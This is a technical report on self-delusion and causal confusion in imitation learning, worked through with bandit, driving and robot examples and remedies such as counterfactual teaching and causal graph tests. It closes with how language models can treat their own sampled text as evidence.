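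$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = \frac{P(\theta)\,Q(a)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,Q(a)} = P(\theta) = \tfrac12.$$

The factor $Q(a)$ cancels, so the imitator's belief does not change and it should expect a prize with probability one half. The same cancellation works over many rounds. The imitator's rule may then depend on everything it has done and seen so far, but given that history, it does not depend on $\theta$. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the general principle, called truncated factorisation, in which we compute the effect of setting a variable by deleting the factor that describes how the variable normally gets its value and keeping all the others.

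In a single round, the false belief only makes the imitator's prediction wrong, since it wins half of the time whatever it believes. The belief matters more if the imitator may try again after finding a frog in box 1. An imitator that treats its first choice as an intervention can infer that the prize is in box 2, but one that conditions on that choice cannot calculate where the prize is. The demonstrator never found a frog, so the model gives this event a probability of zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

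The answer depends on the causal structure, which the recordings again do not show. If a host waited for the player to choose and then put the prize in the chosen box, the recordings would look the same, with a prize in every box the demonstrator opened. But choosing a box would then determine where the prize is, so an imitator would be right to feel certain.

Conditioning the model on success, as some planning methods do, doesn't help. In the two-box game, every recorded action was followed by a prize, so the model would give each box equal probability and predict a prize either way. The imitator would still find a frog in half of its games. Ortega and colleagues explain that the imitator also chooses the desired result, so conditioning on that result introduces false information about $\theta$ in the same way.

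### The five-armed bandit

Self-delusion does more damage when the imitator acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues show this with a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine whose arms pay out at different rates. The best of its five arms pays a reward 75% of the time, and each of the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best but is a little careless, so he pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator sees which arms he pulled and which pulls paid, but nobody tells it which arm was best.

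Let $\theta$ be the best arm and $o$ the result of a pull. After one pull, the two ways of updating give

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

Suppose the imitator starts with a belief of 0.20 in each arm, pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. If it conditions on its own choice, the weight for arm 3 being best is $0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.030$, and the weight for each of the other four is $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.015$. Its new belief in arm 3 is

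$$\frac{0.030}{0.030 + 4 \times 0.015} = 0.33.$$

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the belief becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{0.2 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.2 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.05}{0.65} = 0.08.$$

So the failure makes the first imitator more confident in the arm that failed. Relative to any one of the other arms, pulling arm 3 multiplies the odds in its favour by $0.6/0.1 = 6$, and the missing reward divides them by $0.75/0.25 = 3$, so they double. Five failures in a row on arm 3 would bring the imitator's belief in it to 89%, whereas the correct update would bring it to about 0.1%.

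Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds with each rule. They numbered the arms so that arm 1 was always the best.

| Rule | Arms pulled in rounds 1 to 20 |
|---|---|
| Conditioning | 34333 33333 33333 33333 |
| Conditioning | 21212 11111 11111 11111 |
| Conditioning | 55222 25241 22222 22225 |
| Intervening | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| Intervening | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| Intervening | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

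The imitators that conditioned on their own actions soon settled on one arm, and in two of the three runs it was a bad one. The others kept switching arms for longer and ended up mostly on arm 1. In the last ten rounds of each run, they pulled it 25 times out of 30 in total, compared with 10 out of 30 for the imitators that conditioned on their actions.

In the first run, the imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five rewards, about as many as a bad arm should give. The fourteen failures and five rewards divide the odds of arm 3 against arm 1 by $3^9$, or about 20,000. But the imitator's nineteen choices multiply those odds by $6^{19}$, so it favours arm 3 by about 31 billion to one. An imitator that updated correctly on the same twenty rounds would put the chance that arm 3 is best at about one in 65,000.

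### Why the correct rule is Thompson sampling

Correct beliefs about the hidden fact still have to produce an action. The imitator can choose in two steps. It first draws an arm at random as the supposed best, using its current beliefs as the probabilities. It then does what the demonstrator would do if that arm really were the best, which here means pulling it 60% of the time. Averaged over the draws, the imitator pulls arm $k$ in the next round with probability

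$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,P(k \mid \theta),$$

where $b(\theta)$ is its current belief that arm $\theta$ is the best, and $P(k \mid \theta)$ is how often the demonstrator would pull arm $k$ if it were.

This is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 and which is now a standard way for learning agents to divide their effort between trying out options and using the best one found so far. People often adopt it as a rule of thumb because it works well, but here it follows from imitating the demonstrator while treating one's own actions as interventions. The imitator explores because it sometimes draws an arm that is probably not the best but might be.

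In reinforcement learning, an agent that uses Thompson sampling takes the best action under the hypothesis it has drawn, whereas the imitator takes the demonstrator's action, even when that action is careless. In the long run, the imitator should pull the best arm 60% of the time, as the demonstrator does. The 25 out of 30 above was good luck.

An imitator that conditions on its own actions could follow the same two steps, but it would draw from the wrong beliefs, which narrow too fast for exploration to correct them.

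Under broad conditions, the correct rule converges to the demonstrator's policy, but it may do so slowly. Vuorio and colleagues note that an agent that explored actively might identify the hidden fact sooner. Mistakes also matter less in the bandit, where a bad pull has no effect on later rounds, than on a road that may be icy, where driving too fast can cause a crash. A car that no longer mistakes its own speed for evidence is correctly uncertain about the ice, but under Thompson sampling it would still sometimes draw "dry" and drive at the dry-road speed. The rule removes a false certainty but does not determine what the car can safely do while it is uncertain.

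### When the premises do not hold

The second premise fails if the imitator's observations reveal the hidden fact, as when the imitator in the lane-changing example also has the mirror. If the observations give only a partial clue, the error is smaller the more reliable the clue is. Suppose the two boxes carry a label that points to the prize 90% of the time. An imitator that opens the indicated box should be 90% sure of a prize, but self-delusion makes it 100% sure. The error is then 10 percentage points, compared with 50 without the label.

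Ortega and colleagues think that in many domains the observations are rich enough to identify the task. A camera image of a kitchen, for example, probably leaves little doubt about whether the job is washing up or cooking. Ortega is more cautious about tasks that the demonstrator can only partly observe, because the demonstrator then acts on beliefs that the imitator cannot see.

Observations that arrive later can also correct the imitator, if they are informative enough. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested this on a five-armed bandit, varying how often the demonstrator erred and how often the feedback was wrong. After 2,000 rounds, the imitator that conditioned on its actions either did as well as the demonstrator or failed badly, and a slight change in either error rate could change the outcome. In one case where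 it failed, it picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely, so it chose the right arm in only one run out of five. The imitator that treated its actions as interventions matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information.

A short calculation shows why the switch is so abrupt. Take the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, and suppose the imitator has become convinced of a wrong arm. It pulls that arm 60% of the time, which multiplies the odds in its favour by 6 while the poor results reduce them. It pulls the truly best arm 10% of the time, which counts against the wrong one. The average change per round in the logarithm of the odds, wrong arm against best arm, is

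$$0.6\,\big(\ln 6 - \tfrac12 \ln 3\big) - 0.1\,\big(\ln 6 + \tfrac12 \ln 3\big) \approx 0.51.$$

The change is positive, so the false belief strengthens itself. More reliable feedback would make the change smaller, and it reaches zero when the best arm pays six times in seven and the others once in seven. At that point, one result multiplies the odds by 6, as much as one choice does. A false belief always wears off eventually if the feedback is more reliable than this, but the imitator can be stuck with it for good if the feedback is less reliable.

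Vuorio and colleagues mapped the same trade-off. They varied the demonstrator from one who always pulls the best arm to one who pulls at random, and the feedback from perfect to worthless. Conditioning worked only where the demonstrator was more random than the feedback. This is awkward for engineers, who usually look for skilled and consistent demonstrators. The more reliably a person acts on what he knows, the more an imitator reads into its own actions. (With a demonstrator who chooses at random, the first premise fails and there is no delusion, but there is also nothing worth imitating.)

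They describe another bad case, in which the hidden fact always affects the demonstrator's behaviour but affects the world only in some places. The icy road may be an example. A driver who knows about the ice slows down everywhere, but the ice affects the car only when it brakes or turns. On a long straight, the imitator's only "evidence" about the ice is its own speed, so by the first bend it can assign a high probability to the road being dry.

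The third premise fails if the imitator treats its own actions as interventions. The formulas above do this when someone has written down the whole causal model. Training an imitator to do it from data is harder. Several methods exist, some of which need the demonstrator's help.

Removing memory would also make the third premise false, since an imitator that forgets its actions cannot misread them, but it would also prevent the imitator from learning the hidden fact. In the bandit, the imitator would keep choosing among the arms at random and be right 20% of the time, no better than one that sticks to its first arm. Hiding only the past actions and keeping the rewards doesn't help, because the imitator can't learn from a reward without knowing which arm produced it.

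### Self-delusion and compounding error

Compounding error and self-delusion both appear only when the imitator acts for itself, and both can start from a single poor choice. But according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), compounding error arises largely because the demonstrations don't cover the full range of the task. Vuorio and colleagues consider self-delusion qualitatively different, since compounding error occurs even when nothing is hidden from the imitator.

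In the bandit, the demonstrator pulls every arm at least 10% of the time, so any sequence of pulls and results can occur in the demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the imitator would see histories like its own many times and learn the right response to them when the demonstrator produced them. If the demonstrator pulls arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty and gets poor rewards, arm 3 is almost certainly the best and he has been unlucky. When the imitator has the same history, the poor rewards suggest that arm 3 is not the best. More demonstrations help when a situation is rare, but they don't solve this problem, because the right action depends on who produced the history.

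More data of the same kind therefore don't prevent self-delusion, because they only improve the imitator's estimate of $P(\theta \mid a, o)$, when it needs $P(\theta \mid do(a), o)$. Ortega and colleagues state that the bias remains however much data there is and however flexible the model. They contrast this with ordinary imitation learning, where DAgger's advantage shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the demonstrator.

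Vuorio and colleagues tested this by training a recurrent network, which has a memory, on the same bandit. They generated new demonstrations for every training step, so the data never ran out. On the demonstrator's runs, the network's choices closely matched those of the exact conditioning formula. When the network acted for itself over 100 rounds, it still matched the formula and pulled the best arm much less often than the demonstrator did.

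Vuorio and colleagues found the same pattern in three simulated control tasks, again with unlimited demonstrations. In one, the controls for a spacecraft's left and right engines were sometimes swapped, and only the demonstrator had information about when. Plain behavioural cloning did far worse than an otherwise identical imitator that was also given the hidden information. Some of that difference could arise because an imitator without the information has to work out the controls as it acts. But imitators trained with DAgger, which also lacked the information, quickly approached the performance of the one that had it in all three tasks, so the missing information alone explains little of the difference. The researchers deliberately made the environments noisy to bring out the problem, so the experiment does not show how common it is. DAgger also reduces compounding error, which may explain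 part of its advantage.

Swamy and colleagues instead treat missing information as one kind of misspecification, and they describe the resulting failure as a form of covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in training and those the imitator meets. This is compatible with the analysis of Ortega and colleagues, and both groups predict that the failure persists even with unlimited data. But grouping missing information with other kinds of misspecification obscures a practical difference. If the imitator's network is merely too small, a larger one may solve the problem, while in the bandit a larger one would only reproduce the delusion more exactly.

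### Causal confusion

A third failure looks much the same but can occur even when nothing is hidden from the imitator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One imitator sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the one with the dashboard covered drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

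Some invented numbers show how an imitator could learn such a bad rule. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, the camera records ten frames a second, and the light in each frame shows whether he was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right in 598 of each minute's 600 frames. But a car that follows it will never brake, because the light is off when the car sets out and only braking turns it on.

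De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in two control tasks and three Atari games. Some imitators received the normal observations, and others also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Both groups made almost no errors on held-out demonstrations. But when they acted, the imitators with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the others, or never earned it. In Pong, the extra information improved the imitator's predictions of the demonstrator's actions but lowered its score.

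They also cite a simulated driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues. An imitator that saw the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, but it drove little more than half as far and collided about twice as often. The collision counts varied a lot, so the factor of two is rough.

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that these failures have nothing to do with causality. De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder because they influence both what the imitator now sees and what the demonstrator now does. Spencer and colleagues reply that a confounder has to be hidden, and in these experiments the imitator could see every relevant variable. With unlimited data covering every combination of circumstances, $P(a \mid s)$ and $P(a \mid do(s))$ are the same, and behavioural cloning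 finds the right policy. They attribute the failure to too little data or a misspecified policy class, made worse by the feedback from one action to the next. They agree that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

Spencer and colleagues seem to be right about what more data can do. In the braking example, two frames a minute contradict the false rule, so a long enough recording would expose it. The failures that de Haan and colleagues report at particular data sizes don't contradict this. But the condition about every combination of circumstances is hard to meet. If the demonstrator's previous action always coincides with the real reason for his current one, no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. In the braking example the two do sometimes differ, but in only 120 of the 36,000 frames in an hour of driving.

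Statistical tests on the recordings may not help either. In one of their tasks, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shared with the demonstrator's action. The irrelevant input shared 0.65 bits, and the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Once they took the previous state and action into account, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, so none of the inputs would have counted as a cause under a standard test.

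Their remedy is to train a single network that can act on any subset of the inputs, let it perform the task with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. In the two control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. When the demonstrator is available, asking him what he would do in well-chosen situations can replace the reward, although this did not work in the Atari games.

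Covering the dashboard is enough to fix causal confusion in the car, but hiding the imitator's past actions doesn't fix self-delusion in the bandit, because the imitator needs to remember those actions to interpret the results.

Recorded actions can also depend on something the demonstrator did not know. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline tickets as an example. Experts set a profit margin based on what they know about the season and upcoming events, but the recorded price also depends on operating costs they do not know at the time. An imitator that has only the prices may copy the effect of the costs as if it were part of the experts' policy. More data don't remove this bias if the past prices in the imitator's input were affected by the same costs. Shao and colleagues point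 out that several of these problems can occur together, in which case a method designed for one of them may be insufficient.

In practice, the cause of a failure is often unclear. Several groups have reported imitation-trained cars that keep steering, braking or accelerating simply because they were already doing so. Swamy and colleagues call this behaviour latching and relate it to self-delusion, while de Haan and colleagues interpret some of the same reports as causal confusion. An engineer can narrow down the cause by adding varied demonstrations. If the latching fades, the cause was probably a shortage of data. If it persists when data are plentiful and the network is large, the more likely explanation is that the human drivers had information that the car lacked.

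## Ways to imitate a better-informed demonstrator

More recordings of the same kind don't fix self-delusion, so every remedy needs something else. Some remedies need the demonstrator's time or practice in the environment. Others use only recordings but need a defensible assumption about causes.

### Asking the demonstrator during practice

Ortega and colleagues describe a training procedure for a demonstrator who is present and knows the hidden fact in every practice run. The imitator is a network with a memory, and nobody tells it the fact. Each step of practice goes as follows:

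1. The imitator assigns a probability to each action the demonstrator might take.
2. It draws one action from these probabilities, carries it out and stores it in memory.
3. The demonstrator says what he would have done. The imitator's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that action.
4. The environment responds. The imitator has also predicted this response, and it receives a second loss of the same kind for what actually happened.

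The loss in step 4 is called factual teaching because it concerns something that occurred. The loss in step 3 is called counterfactual teaching because it concerns an action that the demonstrator did not get to take. The demonstrator's answer affects only the loss, and the run continues from the imitator's action.

The five-armed bandit shows why this works. In practice runs where the imitator pulls arm 3 first and gets no reward, arm 3 is the best 8% of the time, which is the correct belief, and the demonstrator names it as his next pull 14% of the time. In recordings that begin the same way, he pulls it again 27% of the time. Only the practice runs contain the frequencies the imitator should learn. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible network trained in this way converges to

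$$P(a_t \mid do(a_1), \dots, do(a_{t-1}),\, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}),$$

which treats the imitator's past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence.

The proof requires each loss to adjust only the prediction it belongs to. Neural networks learn by tracing a loss back through the computation that produced it and changing the weights along the way. The imitator's action influences everything that happens later, so a later loss could be traced back through that action to the probabilities behind it. The imitator might then learn to choose actions that make its later predictions easy, whether or not the demonstrator would choose them. A stop-gradient is an instruction that blocks this route by treating the chosen action as a fixed input. (Ordinary random sampling blocks it anyway, so the instruction is needed only with techniques that can trace a loss through a random choice.)

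Recordings can supply the factual losses but not the counterfactual ones. Suppose a recording begins with the demonstrator pulling arm 2, but the imitator practising on it picks arm 3. The recording doesn't show the reward arm 3 would have given or what the demonstrator would have done next. Switching to a recording that begins with arm 3 would bring back the delusion, because arm 3 is the best arm in 60% of those recordings, whereas the imitator's own choice should leave that probability at 20%. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem that would require explicit hypotheses about the hidden fact.

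The procedure closely resembles DAgger and takes as much of the demonstrator's time. It therefore best suits a demonstrator that is a program, such as a policy trained with full access to a simulator's state.

### What a long history can and cannot do

Even a correctly trained imitator begins each task without the hidden fact and has to work it out from what happens. Swamy and colleagues prove that an imitator trained on its own runs can still match the demonstrator's average performance in the long run, provided that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the imitator can recover from the mistakes it makes before then. Methods that practise in the environment and compare the results with recordings of the demonstrator have the same guarantee, so the demonstrator need not answer questions.

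The guarantee doesn't extend to imitators trained only on recordings. In Swamy and colleagues' simulated control tasks, these imitators did worse with access to the history than without it.

A long-run average can hide many rounds of guesswork. Fifty such rounds are 2.5% of a run of 2,000 rounds but half of a run of 100. The condition about recovering from mistakes may also fail on an icy road, where the first mistake can be a crash.

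The theory also assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout a run, as the best arm does. If the fact changes at every step and affects only that step, such as a horn that sounds once, the history contains nothing useful about its current value.

### Learning the hidden fact from practice

Vuorio and colleagues have the imitator explore the environment instead of asking the demonstrator questions. Their method needs recorded demonstrations and permission to practise there, but not a reward.

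The main idea is to learn to recognise the hidden fact from runs in which no action depended on it. During practice the imitator chooses its speed without knowing whether the road is icy, so its speed is not evidence of ice. A network trained on these runs can therefore learn to detect ice only from how the car responds to the brake.

The network, called the inference model, reads a run and produces a belief about a code $\hat\theta$, which stands for the hidden fact. Another network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the code. Training adjusts both to increase the average of

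$$\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \hat\theta) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\hat\theta \mid \tau_{:t}) \,\|\, q(\hat\theta \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big).$$

Here $q$ is the belief, $\tau_{:t}$ is the run up to step $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the belief has changed since the previous step. The first term favours codes that make the next state predictable, and the second discourages changes of belief that the new evidence doesn't justify. Training a network to approximate a belief in this way is called variational inference.

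The trained inference model then assigns a code to each demonstration, and ordinary behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state and the code. When the imitator acts, it alternates between updating its belief and doing what the demonstrator would do if that belief were correct.

In the bandit, the resulting policy closely matched the exact formula that treats actions as interventions. Vuorio and colleagues also tested the method on the spacecraft with swapped controls, a simulated runner with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. It clearly beat plain behavioural cloning in all three, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third. They also tried GAIL, an adversarial method that practises until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. In theory such methods can handle hidden facts,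 but GAIL beat plain cloning on the spacecraft and did worse on the other two tasks.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers used unlimited demonstrations and did not try to reduce the amount of practice the method needs. The method also keeps the assumption that the hidden fact stays constant during a run. Since the code comes from how the world responds, the method presumably can't find a fact that changes only the demonstrator's behaviour and doesn't affect anything the imitator observes.

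Vuorio and colleagues also show that recordings alone can be enough under strong assumptions, namely that every demonstration is endless and contains every action in every state infinitely often. An imitator could then learn from each recording how that world works and how the demonstrator behaved there. It could compare the consequences of its own actions with those in each recording, and copy the demonstrator's behaviour from the recordings that match. This would work in the bandit because the demonstrator pulls each bad arm 10% of the time. In 1,000 rounds he pulls each one about 100 times, which is enough to tell a payout rate of 25% from one of 75%.

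Learning from recordings alone fails when the demonstrator is careful. If he never drives fast on ice, no recording shows how a fast car behaves there, and the imitator has nothing to compare its own skid with. Swamy and colleagues claim that practice in the environment is necessary to prevent latching. Vuorio and colleagues prove that there are exceptions, but real recordings rarely satisfy their theorem's assumptions, so the claim is probably good advice for most engineers.

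### What a causal graph can settle

Sometimes the missing information doesn't matter, and we can establish this before training. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for this that needs only a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.

In one example, drones film a motorway from above. The footage shows the speeds and positions of the cars, $Z$, and the acceleration $X$ that a driver chooses. It doesn't show the tail light $L$ of the car in front, which the driver sees. Nobody records the reward $Y$, which depends on the acceleration, the positions and the tail light.

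The test is to delete every arrow that leaves $X$ and ask whether the imitator has some set of observations that blocks all remaining paths between $X$ and $Y$. In symbols, it asks for a set $\mathbf{Z}$ of observed variables such that

$$(Y \perp X \mid \mathbf{Z}) \quad \text{in } \mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}},$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$ is the graph without the arrows out of $X$. Once those arrows are gone, the action no longer affects the reward in the graph, so any remaining connection comes from causes that the two share. An open path means that the demonstrator's choice reflected something about the reward that the imitator's choice cannot reflect.

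The motorway graph fails the test because of the path $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$, which the imitator can't block without seeing $L$. Zhang and colleagues show how bad this can be with an example in which every variable is 0 or 1. The driver accelerates exactly when $L$ equals $Z$, which always earns him one point. But $L$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever $Z$ is, so in the footage he seems to accelerate at random. An imitator that copies this behaviour perfectly also accelerates at random, and earns half a point on average.

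If we remove the arrow from $L$ to $Y$, the graph passes. The driver still reacts to the tail light, but the reward now depends only on his acceleration and the positions of the cars. Every remaining path runs through $Z$, which the imitator sees. Copying $P(x \mid z)$ therefore produces the same accelerations in the same positions, and so the same distribution of rewards, even if the imitator doesn't know why the driver sometimes braked.

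The test is complete, meaning that if a graph fails it, no policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator in every world that fits the graph. Zhang and colleagues add that the probabilities in the recordings sometimes make imitation possible even when the graph fails. For tasks with several actions, *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* applies the test to the last action, changes the graph so that the imitator makes that choice, and works backwards to the first.

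The causal graph is hard to know. The answer in the motorway case depends on whether the tail light affects the reward, but the footage records neither the light nor the reward. Someone has to decide this from knowledge of driving, and the guarantee depends on that judgement being correct.

### Past states as instruments

The methods so far concern facts that the demonstrator knew. Recorded actions can also reflect disturbances that he didn't know about, like the operating costs in the airline example, and copying these makes the imitator worse. Economists have a standard tool for this sort of problem, the instrumental variable.

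Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline ticket sales. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so higher prices may appear to attract customers. Fuel costs can be used to correct this mistake because they affect ticket prices but are unrelated to demand for travel. If tickets cost £20 more on average when fuel is expensive, and the airline sells 10 fewer seats, each extra pound reduces sales by half a seat. Holidays don't distort this estimate because they are no more common when fuel is expensive.

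An instrument must be independent of the hidden confounder, be related to the supposed cause, and affect the outcome only through that cause.

In imitation, the supposed cause is the situation and the outcome is the recorded action. Shao and colleagues use the older part of the demonstrator's history as the instrument. Suppose a drone pilot always steers back by half of the drone's deviation from its path. The present deviation is $s = d + g$, where $d$ is the deviation a few seconds ago and $g$ is the effect of a gust since then. The gust also disturbs the recorded action, which is $a = -0.5s + g$. If $d$ and $g$ are independent and each has variance 1, behavioural cloning estimates the slope

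$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} = \frac{-0.5 \times 2 + 1}{2} = 0,$$

and learns that the pilot doesn't correct at all. The old deviation came before the gust, so we can use it as an instrument:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, d)}{\mathrm{Cov}(s, d)} = \frac{-0.5}{1} = -0.5.$$

This is the pilot's actual rule. The general method looks for a policy $\pi$ whose errors average to zero for every older history,

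$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $k$ is how many steps a disturbance lasts. In practice, one model learns to generate the last $k$ steps from the older history, and the policy then trains on these generated histories. Because the policy uses the history, it can also pick up clues about facts that the demonstrator did know.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. In ticket pricing, behavioural cloning scored close to a random policy, with or without the history. A method that used instruments but did not account for the facts known to the demonstrator did better, and the full method did best. Its advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer. When they lasted 20 steps, it performed about as well as the simpler method, because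 a history that old contained little information about current demand.

The method requires that the disturbance simply adds to the intended action and fades within $k$ steps. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the data generally can't confirm $k$, and that the method doesn't suit fields such as healthcare, where disturbances typically act in more complicated ways. It also seems important that, although instruments remove the disturbance, nothing in the training marks the imitator's own actions as interventions, so self-delusion can presumably return.

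### Causal imitation over long tasks

Until recently, researchers had tried methods based on causal graphs mostly on short tasks with few variables. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended them to simulated robots that walk through mazes for up to 2,000 steps. In one task, the demonstrator knows which way a four-legged robot is facing, while the imitator has only a compass. Wind disturbs the compass and also pushes the robot. In the recordings, the compass may point east just when the demonstrator turns right, because the same gust caused both. An imitator that learns to turn right when the compass points east will walk into walls once the wind changes.

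The sequential version of the graph test excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities. Running the test on a graph of 2,000 steps took over four hours, so Tagor and colleagues run it on a few steps and reuse the result throughout the task. This is valid if every influence fades within those few steps and the causal structure is the same at every step.

Choosing the right inputs doesn't prevent compounding error, so they combined the test with methods that let the imitator practise in the environment. One of these, SQIL, gives the imitator a reward of 1 for each of the demonstrator's recorded steps and 0 for each of its own, which teaches it to return to situations like those in the recordings. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each policy reached the goal after the wind or, for the humanoid, the ground tremors had changed.

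| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning, chosen inputs | SQIL, chosen inputs | Cloning, all inputs | SQIL, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The choice of inputs determined whether the four-legged robot usually succeeded or never did. In the large humanoid maze, even the demonstrator mostly failed, so the small differences there mean little.

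It is less clear how much we can learn from this about demonstrators who know more. While the wind stayed as it was in the recordings, the methods that practised in the environment did about equally well with and without the compass. The damage came from relying on a compass that later became misleading. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the disturbance of the compass to 15%, SQIL reached the goal in the medium maze 80.2% of the time with all inputs and 86.5% with the chosen inputs, while GAIL did slightly better with the compass than without it. Leaving out a doubtful sensor also throws away information, so it helps only if the sensor is likely to mislead. As before, somebody has to supply the graph, and an error in it can lead to the wrong choice of inputs.

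### When the demonstrator never has to search

In some tasks, even a perfect solution to self-delusion helps little. Suppose a key is in one of ten drawers, and a note by the door identifies the drawer. The demonstrator already knows where the key is, so he walks past the note and opens the right drawer.

An imitator trained with counterfactual teaching will open a drawer at random, infer from an empty drawer that the key is elsewhere, and try another. It needs 5.5 drawers on average. It would need only one if it read the note, but it never will. The probability that it reads the note is

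$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,P(\text{read the note} \mid \theta),$$

where $b(\theta)$ is its belief that the key is in drawer $\theta$. The demonstrator doesn't read the note wherever the key is, so every term is zero. More practice and more answers from the demonstrator won't change this. If opening a wrong drawer locked the desk, the imitator would succeed one time in ten at a task it could always complete.

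Swamy and colleagues cite an earlier result that supports this conclusion. Imitation with queries and a full history converges to the QMDP approximation, a policy that chooses each action as if all uncertainty would disappear immediately afterwards. Under that assumption, taking a step only to gather information has no benefit.

Imitation therefore needs a second source of guidance here, and a reward for getting the key is the obvious choice. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proposes ADVISOR, a method that trains on an imitation loss and a reinforcement learning loss together and keeps adjusting the weight between them. (The paper uses "imitation gap" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the effect of the demonstrator's extra information.) In the desk example, the imitator should rely on the reward while it is at the door,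 because the demonstrator's choice of drawer looks random from there, and on imitation once it has read the note. In grid worlds, simple multi-agent games and realistic 3D simulations, ADVISOR did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, or a fixed combination of the two.

The drawback is that someone has to define a reward and let the imitator explore, which people often hope to avoid by using imitation. If the demonstrator is a person, it may be easier to hide the key from him too. He will then read the note himself, and the imitator can learn from the recordings to do the same.

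## Language models that continue their own text

A language model's demonstrators are the people who wrote its training text. Because that text already exists, it is too late to hide information from them. Each token, a word or part of a word, is an action, and the text before it is the situation. Pretraining minimises the log loss on the next token, so it is behavioural cloning conditioned on a very long history. The hidden fact $\theta$ is whatever the writer had in mind or in front of her, such as what she had read and was trying to achieve.

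In a conversation, some of the text comes from a person and some from the model. Ortega and colleagues consider three words, of which a person writes the first and third and the model writes the second. The beliefs about $\theta$ that should guide the fourth word are

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2).$$

If a person had written all three words, the product would also contain $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$. Pretraining teaches the model to include that factor, because people wrote every word of the training text. The model's own word, $x_2$, helps in understanding the person's reply, but it is not evidence of what the person knows.

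### An invented author

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name a research paper's author, is uncertain, and samples "Maxwell". Suppose there are 20 equally likely candidates, and people who name a paper's author are always right. If a person wrote "Maxwell", the probability that he is the author would rise from 5% to 100%, but if the model sampled the name, it stays at 5%. The model still computes its next tokens as if a person had written the name, so it may go on to describe Maxwell's other papers and repeat the claim if asked again.

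How much this matters depends on the rest of the text. If the prompt includes the paper's title page, the author is clear and the two calculations give the same result. Ortega and colleagues expect absurd dialogues when the text is ambiguous and the model can't collect more information. They illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot keeps offering cheeseburgers after the customer has said that the menu is tacos. They also warn that adding a model's output to its training corpus will only confirm its delusions.

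In principle, a model could learn to treat the two kinds of token differently. Ortega and colleagues suggest regarding a word and its intervened version as separate symbols, which turns the 8 possible histories of three binary symbols into 64. Chat models already receive markers showing whose turn it is. But if developers fine-tune a model on human-written replies, the model's turns again contain words that somebody chose using knowledge the model lacks.

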